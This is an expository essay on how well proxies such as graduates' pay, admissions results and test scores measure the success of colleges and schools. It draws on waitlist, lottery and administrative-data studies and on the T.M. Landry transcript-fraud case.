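An admissions office admits the first applicant if it maximises its graduates' pay, and the second if it maximises how much the college adds to that pay. Economists call this addition value added, to distinguish it from the level of the outcome.

The choice also affects the two applicants' combined pay. If the first gets the place, they earn $120,000 and $45,000, or $165,000 together. If the second gets it, they earn $118,000 and $70,000, or $188,000 together. The $23,000 difference equals the difference between their gains from admission. Yet the college would publish a higher average salary if it admitted the first applicant, because its figures would include $120,000 instead of $70,000. If it admitted the second, the first applicant's $118,000 would appear in another college's figures.

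To fill in the third column of the table, the college needs to know what happened to people who were similar to its graduates but went elsewhere. More data on the graduates won't help, because they all attended. Rejected applicants are usually a poor comparison because they differ from the ones the college admitted.

### The waitlist study

Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, found a way to make this comparison for twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges, the eight Ivy League colleges plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Less than half of one percent of Americans attend these colleges, but their graduates account for more than 10 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives and a quarter of US senators, according to a passage from the study in Conversable Economist's *How Selective Universities Can Increase Socioeconomic Diversity* (2026). They also make up three-quarters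 of the Supreme Court justices of the last half-century. These figures don't show how much the colleges helped their students, because they would be the same if the colleges taught nothing and only selected teenagers who would have reached these positions anyway.

The researchers linked admissions records from several colleges to test scores and federal tax records. They focused on waitlisted applicants, only some of whom later got in. If the choice between them had nothing to do with their prospects, any later difference in their careers would come from the college.

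But a college might have picked the most promising people from its waitlist. In an earlier draft of the study, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) tested for this by checking whether other Ivy-Plus colleges accepted those applicants more often too. Applicants admitted from one college's waitlist were no more likely to get into another than waitlisted applicants the first college finally rejected. The choices seem to have depended on chance circumstances at each college, such as an orchestra needing a particular instrument or one reader liking an essay. The test assumes that Ivy-Plus colleges tend to agree about merit, which seems safe because they look for similar qualities.

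The gain also depends on where a rejected applicant ends up. In the draft, admission from the waitlist helped applicants much more when their alternative was a college that sent few students into the top 1 percent. The researchers used this pattern to estimate the effect of attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university, such as a leading state campus. In the published version, attending an Ivy-Plus college

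- raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners by 50 percent,
- nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school, and
- almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm.

These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 students would have reached the top 1 percent after attending the public university, a 50 percent increase would raise that number to 15.

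### Average rank and the top 1 percent

In the same waitlist comparison, the 2023 draft reported that the colleges had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on students' average earnings rank (their position among all earners of the same age) and no clear effect on their chance of reaching the top quarter. Most of these applicants were heading for good incomes wherever they went, and the colleges' effect was concentrated among the very highest earners.

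Average rank is a poor measure of changes at the top, so an office that maximised it would give those changes little weight. Suppose 5 students in a class of 100 move from the 97th percentile to the 99.5th, and each one's pay rises from $200,000 to $700,000. The class's average pay rises by $25,000, but its average rank rises by only about an eighth of a percentile point, which few studies could detect.

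The choice of outcome explains much of an old, apparent disagreement about whether attending a more selective college matters. Dale and Krueger (2002) compared students who had been accepted and rejected by similar sets of colleges but attended colleges of different selectivity. Their well-known finding was that a more selective college made little difference to average earnings. When Chetty and colleagues applied the same approach to their own data, they also found very small effects on average earnings, but large effects on reaching the top 1 percent, elite graduate schools and prestigious firms. Researchers who looked only at averages could easily have concluded that the choice of college hardly mattered.

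The result for prestigious firms needs more caution than the result for earnings, because its measure may suffer from what psychologists call criterion contamination, a problem the earnings measure doesn't have. The researchers counted a firm as prestigious if an unusually large share of its staff came from Ivy-Plus colleges even though its pay was not exceptionally high. The top of the list overlaps closely with outside rankings of hospitals, research institutions and other non-profit organisations, so the measure does capture something that other people recognise as prestige. But a mediocre firm whose founders liked to hire from their old college could also get onto the list. To some extent, then, the near-tripling reflects Ivy-Plus graduates going to work where other Ivy-Plus graduates work.

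Another difficulty with using such outcomes as an objective is that the number of places is fixed. At any age, only 1 percent of earners can be in the top 1 percent, and there are only nine seats on the Supreme Court. If a college helps one of its students into such a position, somebody else misses out. The student gains, but the country may not unless the student does the job better than the person who would otherwise have had it, which none of the three outcomes measures.

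### Which applicants does the evidence favour?

The researchers also examined which parts of an application are associated with later success. Opportunity Insights, a research group that worked on the study, provided figures to accompany the July 2023 version. Ivy-Plus applicants with high academic ratings were 3.6 percentage points more likely than other applicants to reach the top 1 percent of earners (the average was 11.4 percent) and 7.3 points more likely to work at a prestigious firm (the average was 22.4 percent). Being the child of an alumnus, having a high non-academic rating or being a recruited athlete had either no relationship to these outcomes or a negative one.

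This is a strong case for relying on academic ratings if the office wants as many of its graduates as possible to reach the top. The researchers estimated that academically strong applicants would do best after attending an Ivy-Plus college. But the draft found no significant differences in the colleges' effect between applicants with higher and lower SAT scores, or between those from richer and poorer families. An office that wanted to maximise gain, meaning how much attending improves an applicant's outcomes, would therefore learn little from a test score. It would do better to ask where the applicant would otherwise go, because the gain was largest for people with weak alternatives.

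An office might also have good reasons to value the qualities that failed to predict success. For example, a college that wants a good orchestra for its own sake could admit a talented bassoonist even if she is unlikely to become rich.

### Targeting by prediction or by effect

A college could estimate gains more directly if it chose some people at random. This is hard to arrange for admission itself, although a lottery among well-qualified applicants would work. It is easier for smaller decisions about enrolled students. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess (2023) analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 college students who needed to renew their financial aid applications. The organisers sent reminders to a random selection of students, so the researchers could see how much the reminders changed behaviour.

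Reminders to renew most helped students who had a middling chance of renewing by themselves. For a college that can remind only half its students, the obvious plan of reminding those predicted to be least likely to renew turned out to be harmful.

For example, suppose a reminder raises one student's chance of renewing from 5 to 6 percent, a second student's from 50 to 60 percent and a third's from 95 to 96 percent. The first student seems to need the most help but hardly responds to the reminder, perhaps because they have already decided to leave. The third would almost certainly have renewed anyway. Even a perfect prediction of who will renew without a reminder can't show which student a reminder would help most, because it contains no information about the reminder's effect.

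In one year of the experiment, reminding everyone raised the share of students who filed early by 6.4 percentage points, from 37 percent. The researchers estimated that reminding a well-chosen half of the students would have achieved about three-quarters of that increase. Their preferred method combined predictions of outcomes with estimates of the reminders' effect, because effects are harder to estimate accurately.

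The right target in admissions may be different, because a college education does much more than a reminder and may not help students with middling prospects the most. Admissions offices would still need to compare similar people who did and didn't get the help. Few have such a comparison, and making one for the waitlist study required tax records and the cooperation of several colleges.

### The make-up of the class

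So far, each applicant has had a score that doesn't depend on who else gets in. But a college may also care about the class as a whole. It may want students from many backgrounds because they learn from one another, or because its graduates will fill many of the country's powerful positions. Admitting the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores won't necessarily produce such a class.

Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with comparable test scores. About two-thirds of the gap came from higher admission rates, and the rest from differences in who applied and who accepted an offer. In the draft, 46 percent of the admissions advantage came from preferences for alumni's children, 31 percent from non-academic ratings and 24 percent from athletic recruitment. Flagship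 public universities gave rich applicants no such advantage.

The researchers simulated a policy that removed these advantages and filled the free places with students who had the same spread of test scores as the existing class. The share of students from the bottom 95 percent of families by income rose by 8.8 percentage points, so the colleges could have admitted a less wealthy class with the same test scores. They may have had another aim, even if they never wrote it down. Conversable Economist points out that these colleges depend heavily on donations, and that the prospect of future gifts gives them a financial reason to favour the children of alumni and of the very rich.

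Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that a college that wants a more varied class should not hide applicants' backgrounds from the formula that predicts their grades. In their view, the college should make the most accurate predictions it can and account for fairness when it decides whom to admit, for example by setting different admission thresholds for different groups. In an example based on college admissions, they show that including variables such as race can improve both the academic results and the fairness of the outcome.

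Suppose, as an invented example, that two groups of applicants have the same test score, but one group had expensive tutoring and the other had none. At college, the tutored students average a 3.2 GPA and the untutored students 3.6. A formula that ignores tutoring predicts 3.4 for everyone, so it ranks the two groups equally. A formula that includes tutoring ranks the untutored students higher, so admitting students by that ranking gives the college both better grades and more students who couldn't afford a tutor.

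US law now limits this approach. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, so Gaebler and colleagues left race out of their admissions models. Lee and colleagues studied four years of applications to a selective American college and found that removing race from a ranking algorithm made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

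Inaccurate predictions can also affect the make-up of a class. A formula with little information about individuals makes predictions close to the average for applicants with similar backgrounds, so outstanding people from groups with low averages are hard to spot. Gaebler and colleagues estimated that perfectly predicting grades at the policy school would roughly double the number of students from the lowest-ranked fifth of undergraduate colleges. Their share of the class would still rise by only a few percentage points, and test scores did little to close the gap.

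Much of any ranking is also less certain than it looks. Lee and colleagues repeatedly retrained the same algorithm, each time on a different random sample of the same past applications. At most 9 percent of applicants were in the top 20 percent every time, compared with the full 20 percent if the rankings had been perfectly stable. More than half of each version's top group therefore missed the top group in at least one other version. This instability can decide who gets in, because the college's staff add good applicants to the class as they read, and the class may be full before they reach the later files.

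A college that admits strictly in order of predicted grades treats many near-ties as clear differences. If it replaced an applicant just above the cutoff with one just below it who spoke a rare language or had a different upbringing, average grades would probably fall very little.

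## Do admissions results show that a school has done well?

A high school can count how many of its pupils got into college and which colleges admitted them, and parents can use these results to choose a school. Admission then serves as a proxy for what the parents want, a school that prepares their child to do well at college and afterwards.

Admissions results are an attractive proxy for how well a school has done. They usually arrive before pupils leave school, about four years before most of them could earn a bachelor's degree. They are easy to count, and colleges decide them, whereas a school awards its own grades. Parents who never went to college may also find it easier to recognise a well-known college such as Harvard than to judge a maths lesson.

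### What else produces good admissions results

Suppose published results show that 80 of every 100 pupils at one school enter a four-year college, and 35 of every 100 at another. If 78 of the first school's pupils and 20 of the second's would have done so whichever school they attended, the first school raised the number by 2 and the second by 15, but the published results don't show these increases.

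Much of what pupils would achieve regardless of their school depends on family income. *The Promise of College Completion* (2011), a report by the American charter school network KIPP, gives national figures. (Charter schools are publicly funded but run independently of local school districts.) In the richest quarter of families, 90 percent of young people entered college and 82 percent had a degree by age 24. In the poorest quarter, 41 percent entered and 8 percent had a degree by that age. Even among high-achieving pupils, those from high-income families were more than 2.5 times as likely to graduate from college as those from low-income families.

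Colleges' preferences affect the results too. Chetty and colleagues found that Ivy-Plus colleges favoured alumni's children and recruited athletes, so a school with many such pupils will do better at those colleges regardless of how well it teaches.

A school can also improve its percentage by choosing whom to count. If 100 pupils start ninth grade, 60 reach the final year and 54 of those go to college, the school can advertise a rate of 90 percent, although only 54 percent of the original 100 did. KIPP counts everyone who finished eighth grade at one of its schools, including those who later dropped out of high school, but it leaves out pupils who left earlier. Its middle schools usually start in fifth grade, and in 2010 about 12 percent of KIPP pupils left during the year or didn't return for the next. At that rate, only about 60 of every 100 fifth-graders would finish eighth grade and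 be counted.

### From test scores to college entry

Test scores are available even earlier than admissions results, and governments often judge schools by them. If both are good proxies, a school that raises its pupils' scores should also get more of them into college, and those pupils should finish their degrees and earn more.

Charter schools are a good place to check this because many hold a lottery when they have too many applicants, so the winners and losers are similar at the start. *Diverse Paths to College Success* (Cohodes and Pineda, 2024) followed 12,394 applicants to 15 urban charter schools in Massachusetts and 3,026 applicants to 9 nonurban ones. All 24 schools held lotteries between 2002 and 2014.

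Some lottery winners went elsewhere and some losers got into a charter school later, so the researchers divided the difference in outcomes between winners and losers by the difference in their charter attendance rates. For example, if winning raises charter attendance by 50 percentage points and college graduation by 2 points, then attending raises graduation by about 4 points among pupils whose choice of school depended on the lottery. In the table, "comparison" means similar pupils who lost the lottery and didn't attend a charter school. Test scores are in standard deviations from the state average.

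| Outcome | Urban comparison | Effect of urban charter | Nonurban comparison | Effect of nonurban charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths score after two years | −0.32 | +0.46 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| English score after two years | −0.34 | +0.30 | 0.47 | −0.14 |
| Took an Advanced Placement exam | 32% | +13 points | 49% | −28 points |
| At a four-year college two years after high school | 35% | +8 points | 55% | +11 points |
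| Bachelor's degree six years after high school | 23% | +4 points | 50% | +10 points |

Most of the urban schools followed the "No Excuses" model, with long school days, high expectations and strict discipline. They greatly raised test scores and got more pupils into college. *Stand and Deliver* (Angrist, Cohodes and colleagues, 2013) had found similar results for charter high schools in Boston.

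In the nonurban charter schools, which used more varied teaching methods, scores fell but college entry rose. Anyone judging these schools by their scores would have concluded that they harmed their pupils' prospects. Advanced Placement exams, which test college-level work, would have been just as misleading. Pupils at these schools were 54 percentage points less likely to have access to an Advanced Placement class, so fewer took the exams, but those who did scored about as well as the comparison group.

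The nonurban results are less certain than the urban ones. The researchers included only pupils who were in Massachusetts public schools in ninth grade, and nonurban lottery winners were 5.6 percentage points more likely than losers to meet that condition. If the missing losers were mostly strong pupils who had left for private schools, the comparison group would be too weak and the charter schools' effect would look too large. The researchers point out that the effect is even larger when they include everyone and count missing pupils as not graduating, but the smaller figure could still be somewhat exaggerated.

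The study also doesn't explain why scores and college entry moved in opposite directions. Nonurban pupils already scored well above the state average, so a small drop may have mattered little for college. In a national lottery study cited by Cohodes and Pineda, Place and Gleason (2019) found that charter middle schools had no effect on college entry or graduation on average, and that a school's effect on test scores was unrelated to its effect on college outcomes.

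### From college entry to a degree

The two groups of Massachusetts schools look similar when judged by college entry, with gains of 8 points for the urban schools and 11 for the nonurban schools, but quite different when judged by degrees. The urban schools' gain in degrees was about 4 points, half their gain in college entry, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly zero to 8. The nonurban schools' gain was still about 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 18. *Different Paths to College Success* (2026), the published version of the study, describes the nonurban gain in graduation as more than twice the urban one.

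The difference arose after pupils enrolled. Urban charter pupils who entered college were no more likely to finish than other entrants, so some of the additional entrants dropped out. Nonurban charter pupils who enrolled were more likely to finish. Admissions results don't measure how well a school prepares its pupils for college work.

KIPP found an even wider gap between entry and graduation when it tracked its former pupils. In its 2011 report, 89 percent of those who had finished eighth grade at least five years earlier had entered a two- or four-year college, almost the same share as among young people from the richest quarter of American families. But among those who had finished eighth grade at least ten years earlier, only 33 percent had a four-year degree, compared with 82 percent in the richest quarter.

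Although its college entry rate was 89 percent, KIPP set a goal of 75 percent completing a four-year degree. It renamed its support programme from KIPP To College to KIPP Through College. The programme already helped pupils choose and apply to colleges, and it now put more emphasis on helping them settle in, manage their money and graduate. Time praised the network for judging itself by college completion when its entry figures were much better. By autumn 2016, according to KIPP's survey of its alumni, the completion rate had risen to 44 percent, while 81 percent were entering college.

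KIPP also noted that its 33 percent college completion rate was four times the rate for young people from low-income families. Its schools may not have caused all of that difference, because families who seek out a demanding school may differ from others with the same income. The figure came from just two schools, and Zehr (2011) observed in *KIPP Finds One-Third of Its First Students Earned 4-Year Degree* that the report didn't say how many pupils it covered.

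The research firm Mathematica later used KIPP's admissions lotteries to make a fairer comparison. Its *Long-Term Impacts of KIPP Middle Schools on College Enrollment* (2019) followed 1,177 pupils who had applied to 13 KIPP middle schools in 2008 or 2009. An offer of a place raised the chance of enrolling in a four-year college by 6.9 percentage points. Two years later, 33 percent of KIPP pupils were still enrolled, compared with 24 percent of similar pupils who hadn't attended KIPP, but the difference was not statistically significant.

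Nichols-Barrer, Steele and Bartlett then followed pupils for longer in *Long-Term Impacts of KIPP Middle and High Schools on College Enrollment* (2023). The effect of KIPP middle schools on four-year college entry was positive but no longer statistically significant. In the two oldest groups, similar shares of pupils with and without an offer of a place had graduated or were on track to graduate. A modest effect on degrees is still possible, but the study gives little support for the large one that KIPP's fourfold comparison suggested.

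Pupils who attended both a KIPP middle school and a KIPP high school did much better. *KIPP schools are game changers* (Jacobs, 2023) reports that they were 31 percentage points more likely to enter a four-year college than similar pupils who had lost the lottery, and 19 points more likely to graduate within five years. Even for these pupils, the gain in graduation was well below the gain in entry. Their better results may mean that pupils need support for longer, as KIPP had argued in 2011. But the middle school lottery doesn't determine who goes on to a KIPP high school, so the findings depend on how well the researchers accounted for differences between pupils who stayed and those who left.

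### From college to earnings

Dobbie and Fryer (2020), in *Charter Schools and Labor Market Outcomes*, used Texas administrative records to follow pupils into the early years of their working lives. They had no lotteries to work with, so they matched charter pupils with pupils at other schools who had looked about equally likely to attend a charter school. Matching can't remove differences that are missing from the records, such as how ambitious a pupil's parents are.

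On average, the charter schools lowered earnings but had no effect on test scores. The No Excuses schools raised test scores and four-year college entry. Their estimated effect on earnings was almost exactly what the usual relationship between scores and wages would predict, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The other charter schools lowered test scores, college entry and earnings, and earnings fell by more than the drop in scores would predict.

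Dobbie and Fryer's 2017 draft also compared individual schools. Schools that lowered scores tended to lower earnings, but schools that raised scores had no discernible effect on earnings. A school's effect on four-year college entry was more informative, because it predicted the school's effect on earnings among both the better and the worse schools. The effect on high school graduation did too.

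This is the best evidence here in favour of judging schools by college entry. But it is about how much each school changed its pupils' chances of going to college, not how many went. Early pay is also an awkward measure for this purpose, because pupils who go to college start full-time work later than those who don't.

### T.M. Landry

T.M. Landry College Preparatory School was a private school in Breaux Bridge, Louisiana, run by Michael and Tracey Landry. It had about 100 pupils of all ages, most of them Black and from working-class families. The school won praise for sending all its graduates to college, some of them to Harvard, Yale and Stanford. More than eight million people watched a video of a 16-year-old pupil opening his acceptance letter from Harvard.

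In November 2018 the New York Times reported that the school had falsified transcripts and invented achievements and stories of hardship for pupils' college applications. The reporters interviewed 46 people and examined school and court records. According to the article, which The Irish Times reprinted, one application described a pupil who had taken four years of honours English, won a baseball award and founded a programme for the children of alcoholics. The pupil said none of this was true. Pupils and teachers also described physical and emotional abuse. The Landrys denied falsifying applications and abusing children, although Michael Landry admitted hitting pupils.

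Even the genuine successes were weak evidence of good teaching. In *How a Small Louisiana School Misled Families and Thwarted Students’ College Dreams*, Shaw (2026) interviewed the reporters, Erica Green and Katie Benner, about the book they later wrote on the school. Two brothers who got into Stanford and Harvard had already excelled at another private school and had moved to T.M. Landry only about a year earlier. Benner said that recruiting a promising 16-year-old was a much surer way to get someone into Harvard than teaching a small child for years.

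Pupils' college records fit this explanation. The school had about 50 graduates by 2018, and those who did well at college had often spent only a short time at the school. Several who had attended it for years withdrew from college or moved to less demanding courses. If the school had taught well, pupils who stayed longer should have done better at college.

Parents had little other evidence of how the school was doing, because the Landrys told them not to discuss schoolwork with their children. One father, whose older child had gone from T.M. Landry to an Ivy League college, enrolled his son Colin at the school at about age three. When he eventually saw some of Colin's work, it was worse than he expected, so he had Colin assessed at an outside tutoring centre and learned that the boy was doing badly. He told other parents, and once they realised that the younger children weren't learning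 much, the school began to collapse, and it has since closed.

### Using admissions results more carefully

One case of alleged fraud doesn't show how common fraud is. But even accurate admissions results aren't a sound basis for ranking schools that take different pupils, whether the ranking counts all college places or only those at famous colleges.

Admissions results are more useful with a comparison group. If a school holds an admissions lottery, it can check whether winners enter four-year colleges more often than losers. The Texas study suggests that a rise in four-year college entry is a better early sign of later earnings than a rise in test scores. Places at selective colleges can also be informative when compared this way. In Massachusetts, the nonurban schools' gains were mostly at highly competitive colleges, and those pupils went on to graduate. Without a lottery, a school can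 compare its pupils with others who had similar earlier marks and family incomes, though this will miss some differences between families.

A school can also use admissions results to spot problems. If its intake hasn't changed but far fewer pupils get into college than last year, something may have gone wrong with the teaching or the applications. The school can investigate years before any degree results arrive. Stable results don't rule out problems, because they don't show whether former pupils are coping at college.

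Parents can ask a school how long its successful applicants had been there, how many of their original classmates left, and how many former pupils have finished a degree. Parents at T.M. Landry would have learned far more from honest answers to these questions than from the videos.

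## What does a salary tell us about success?

Many people go to college to prepare for a career, so college guides and government statistics often report what graduates earn. *The Returns to College(s)* (Mountjoy and Hickman, 2021) reports that at least 30 American states also base some of their funding for public colleges on student outcomes. But pay alone can mislead people about how a career will develop, what the college contributed, whether the work suits the graduate, and whether it benefits anyone else.

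### The case for salary

US employers report wages to their state for unemployment insurance, and these records cover about 90 percent of the civilian workforce. Mountjoy and Hickman used them to follow 422,949 people who graduated from a public high school in Texas between 1999 and 2008 and started at one of 30 public universities there. Eight to ten years after starting college, 85 percent of them had recorded earnings in Texas, which is probably a higher share than would reply to a survey of graduates.

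Pay records are also hard for a school to fake, because they come from what employers report to the tax authorities, whereas a school writes its own transcripts. Across colleges, average pay in the Texas records correlated .98 with the averages that other researchers had calculated from national tax records.

Salary also puts very different careers on one scale. A B in chemistry and a B in history may reflect different standards, but $50,000 pays the same rent for a chemist as for a historian in the same city. Salary records let a government compare thousands of degrees, as the United States now does with its earnings test.

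People with debts have good reason to care about pay. A graduate who borrows $30,000 at 6 percent interest and repays it over ten years pays about $4,000 a year. That is 13 percent of a $30,000 salary before tax, but only 5 percent of an $80,000 salary.

The records leave out self-employed people, independent contractors and some federal employees, and Texas has no record of what people earn after they move away. Mountjoy and Hickman couldn't tell unemployed people from those who had left the state, so they averaged pay only over people with some earnings. Such an average can hide unemployment. If 60 of 100 graduates earn $70,000 each and the other 40 have no work, the average is $70,000 among earners but $42,000 among all 100. Leaving out people without earnings doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison of Texas colleges, because a college's effect on pay was unrelated to its effect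 on whether former students appeared in the records.

### Early pay and lifetime pay

A student choosing a career may care about 40 years of earnings, but a college can't wait that long for the figures. Researchers have the same problem. Haider and Solon (2006), in *Life-Cycle Variation in the Association between Current and Lifetime Earnings*, counted 14 articles in a leading economics journal in 2003 that ran regressions on people's income. All of them used short-term income, although most seemed to be about longer-term income.

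To see how much this matters, Haider and Solon used the Social Security earnings records of American men born in the early 1930s. For each age, they estimated how closely pay at that age followed lifetime earnings:

log of pay at that age = constant + λ × log of lifetime earnings + error.

On average, a man whose lifetime earnings were 10 percent above another's earned only about 2.4 percent more at age 19. The difference rose to about 10 percent at age 32 and fell somewhat in the late forties.

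Early pay understates the differences between people because the highest eventual earners often train for longer, and their pay then grows faster. In a hypothetical case, a trainee surgeon earns $65,000 at 28 and a sales manager earns $75,000. At 45, the surgeon earns $400,000 and the manager $110,000. A college that judged its courses by pay at 28 would conclude the manager had chosen better.

The same problem affects estimates of a course's effect. Suppose a course raises lifetime earnings by 10 percent, and the analyst measures pay at an age when λ is 0.5. If the effect grows with age in the usual way, the analyst will find a gain of only about 5 percent.

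Pay in the early thirties is therefore a much better guide than a first salary. But these estimates come from men who started work around the 1950s. People now study for longer, and women are more likely than men to take time away from work for children, so the best age for measuring pay may be different today. It may also be later for doctors than for plumbers.

### How much of the difference in pay comes from the college?

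Students who attended MIT earn $104,700 on average, nearly four times the $27,700 average for those who attended Alabama State. But MIT's new students average 1530 out of 1600 on the SAT, compared with about 860 at Alabama State, and far fewer come from poor families, so many of them would have earned more wherever they had gone to college.

Mountjoy and Hickman separated the two explanations with a version of Dale and Krueger's method, comparing students who were admitted to the same Texas universities but chose different ones. For example, students who got into both Houston and Texas Tech had similar enough ambitions to apply to both, and both colleges thought them good enough to admit. If those who chose Houston later earn more than those who chose Texas Tech, Houston has probably added more to its students' pay.

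The comparison works only if students with the same offers have similar prospects. To check this, the researchers predicted each student's pay from test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and other information from before college. Among all students, the predictions differed between colleges nearly as much as actual pay did, and the colleges' teaching could not have caused those differences in the predictions. Among students with the same offers, the predictions differed very little between colleges. Students may still have differed in ways that nobody recorded, but further adjustments for their school records barely changed the results.

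Matching students by their offers made a large difference to the estimates.

| Measure for the 30 colleges | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of annual pay | $8,066 | $1,327 |
| Standard deviation of the share who complete a degree | 17.9 points | 3.7 points |

The typical difference in pay between colleges shrank by about five-sixths, to roughly 3 percent of average pay. Average pay was also a poor measure of a college's value added, with a correlation of only .20. If one college's former students earned $10,000 more than another's, the college had added, on average, only about $330 more to their pay, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Degree completion rates were more informative, with a correlation of about .50 between a college's rate and its effect on completion.

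An analyst without admissions records might instead adjust for test scores, family income and school behaviour. In Texas, these adjustments removed only about half of the gap between most colleges and the University of Texas at Austin. The rest would have looked like an effect of the college, but most of it disappeared when the researchers compared students with the same admission offers.

When we measure salary also matters. Students who chose a more selective college earned a little more in their first few years of work, but the advantage then faded to zero. Mountjoy and Hickman suggest that employers initially treat a selective college as a sign of ability and later learn how well each person works. Early pay can therefore understate differences between people and overstate the benefit of a selective college.

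The study covers only public universities in Texas, not the private colleges where Chetty and colleagues found large effects on reaching the top 1 percent. It also doesn't cover people deciding whether to go to college at all. Its estimates come from the 125,876 students who could be compared with someone who had the same choice of colleges. Still, the results give students little reason to choose between two ordinary public universities by their graduates' average pay. Forty-seven percent of the students enrolled at the college on their list with the highest value added for earnings, compared with the 46 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

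### Pay and job satisfaction

Even if a college raises someone's pay, that person may not enjoy the work. *The Relationship between Pay and Job Satisfaction* (Judge, Piccolo and colleagues, 2010) combined 115 correlations from 92 separate groups of workers. Pay correlated at .15 with job satisfaction and at .23 with satisfaction with the pay itself.

A correlation of .15 is very weak. If pay and satisfaction both follow bell-shaped distributions, the better paid of two randomly chosen workers will be the more satisfied one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if pay and satisfaction were unrelated.

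The work itself is a better guide to job satisfaction than salary. 80,000 Hours' *Job satisfaction research*, a review by a charity that gives career advice, reports a meta-analysis of five job characteristics that salary data don't record, including variety, independence and feedback. These characteristics had an average correlation with job satisfaction of .57 among people with a strong wish to learn and develop at work, and .32 among people with little such wish. The true relationship may be weaker, because workers often rate both their jobs and their satisfaction, and a cheerful person may rate both highly.

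A raise may still be valuable despite the weak correlation with pay. Employers may have to pay more for unpleasant work, in which case the benefits of the money and the drawbacks of the job partly cancel out in the data.

### Compensating differentials

Suppose a hospital offers a nurse $90,000 to work nights or $78,000 to work days. If she chooses days, the better hours are worth at least $12,000 a year to her. Economists call the gap a compensating differential because it compensates people for accepting worse hours. Someone comparing salaries would count her choice as a loss of $12,000, even though she prefers it.

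What matters to her is

value of the job = pay + the value she places on its conditions.

The second part differs from person to person. A colleague who values daytime work at only $5,000 will take the night job and be $7,000 better off by her own standards. The hospital will tend to settle on a pay gap that fills both shifts, so $12,000 roughly measures what the hours are worth to a nurse who finds the two jobs equally attractive, but not what they are worth to everyone else.

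Accounting for working hours can also reverse a ranking based on salary. A lawyer who earns $100,000 a year for 70 hours a week makes about $27 an hour, while an accountant who earns $70,000 a year for 40 hours a week makes about $34.

Badly paid jobs may have no hidden attractions. Someone with few qualifications may only have a choice of jobs that are unpleasant and badly paid, while a sought-after engineer can get high pay, interesting work and a pleasant office. A compensating differential is a comparison between jobs open to the same person. Researchers who compare different people will often find that good pay and good conditions go together, even when each person had to give up some of one to get more of the other.

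### Income and happiness

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that emotional well-being rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000. If they were right, a college that raised its graduates' pay from $100,000 to $150,000 would not improve their day-to-day happiness.

Killingsworth (2021) reached a different conclusion in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, using more than a million reports of how people felt during the day. Happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, with no sign of levelling off. This means that going from $30,000 to $60,000 was associated with the same rise in happiness as going from $60,000 to $120,000, so an extra $30,000 was associated with a smaller rise for people who already earned more.

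Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the data from the 2021 study and found that happiness levels off only among the least happy 20 percent of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, happiness in this group stops rising at an income of about $100,000. It keeps rising steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest group it rises faster above $100,000.

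Part of the original disagreement came from a faulty proxy. Kahneman and Deaton used yes-or-no questions about people's recent feelings. Many people gave the happiest answers available, so the measure couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. It mostly measured unhappiness, and the levelling-off it showed turned out to be real for unhappy people.

Income is still only weakly related to happiness. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, median happiness differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale. None of these studies assigned incomes at random, so some of the difference may arise because happier or healthier people earn more. They also used household income, which includes a partner's pay. The results give good reason to doubt that money stops mattering at $75,000, but they don't make salary a good measure of which graduates are happy.

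### Ten graduates from each programme

The logarithmic pattern also affects how a college should summarise its graduates' pay. Here are ten invented salaries from each of two programmes, in thousands of dollars.

- Programme A: 30, 32, 34, 36, 38, 40, 42, 44, 380, 390
- Programme B: 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 425

Suppose a salary of $400,000 is enough to reach the top 1 percent of earners.

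| Summary | Programme A | Programme B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $106,600 | $100,000 | A |
| Median | $39,000 | $65,000 | B |
| Share in the top 1 percent | 0% | 10% | B |
| Mean on a logarithmic scale, converted back to dollars | $59,000 | $77,000 | B |

Most students would probably prefer B despite its lower mean, because everyone there earns at least $55,000, while eight of A's ten graduates earn less than that. If happiness follows the logarithm of pay, the last row is the best guide to the whole group's happiness, and B is well ahead on that measure.

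The top 1 percent measure depends on one person in this example. If the graduate on $425,000 took a lower-paid job, B's share would fall from 10 percent to zero. The measure depends just as much on the cut-off. If the top 1 percent started at $375,000, A would have two graduates in it and B only one. Researchers can detect real changes at the top when they have thousands of graduates, but a small programme may move up or down a ranking because one person sold a company.

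### Pay and the good of others

A graduate, or a college with a public mission, may also want the graduate's work to benefit other people. Employers pay for what they get out of the work, but usually not for its benefits to others. They also may not bear the cost of harm to others. Economists call these effects on other people externalities.

Suppose a teacher earns $60,000 a year, and her lessons bring other people another $40,000 in benefits she isn't paid for. A trader earns $200,000, of which $120,000 comes from taking profits slightly before someone else would have. If their pay otherwise matches the value of their work, the teacher contributes $100,000 and the trader $80,000. As a proxy for social contribution, the teacher's salary is deficient because it leaves out the $40,000, and the trader's is contaminated because it includes the $120,000.

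Pay also depends on how easily an employer can replace a worker. A city needs its rubbish collected, but it doesn't have to pay each collector much if many people are able and willing to do the job. The wage reflects the difference one more worker makes, which can be small even when the work as a whole is essential.

*Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2017) uses earlier estimates of externalities in different professions to study whether taxes could encourage talented people to follow a calling instead of the highest salary. The estimates suggest that high-paying professions tend to have negative externalities and low-paying ones positive externalities. An earlier version of the study names finance and law as high-paying examples, and teaching and scientific research as low-paying ones.

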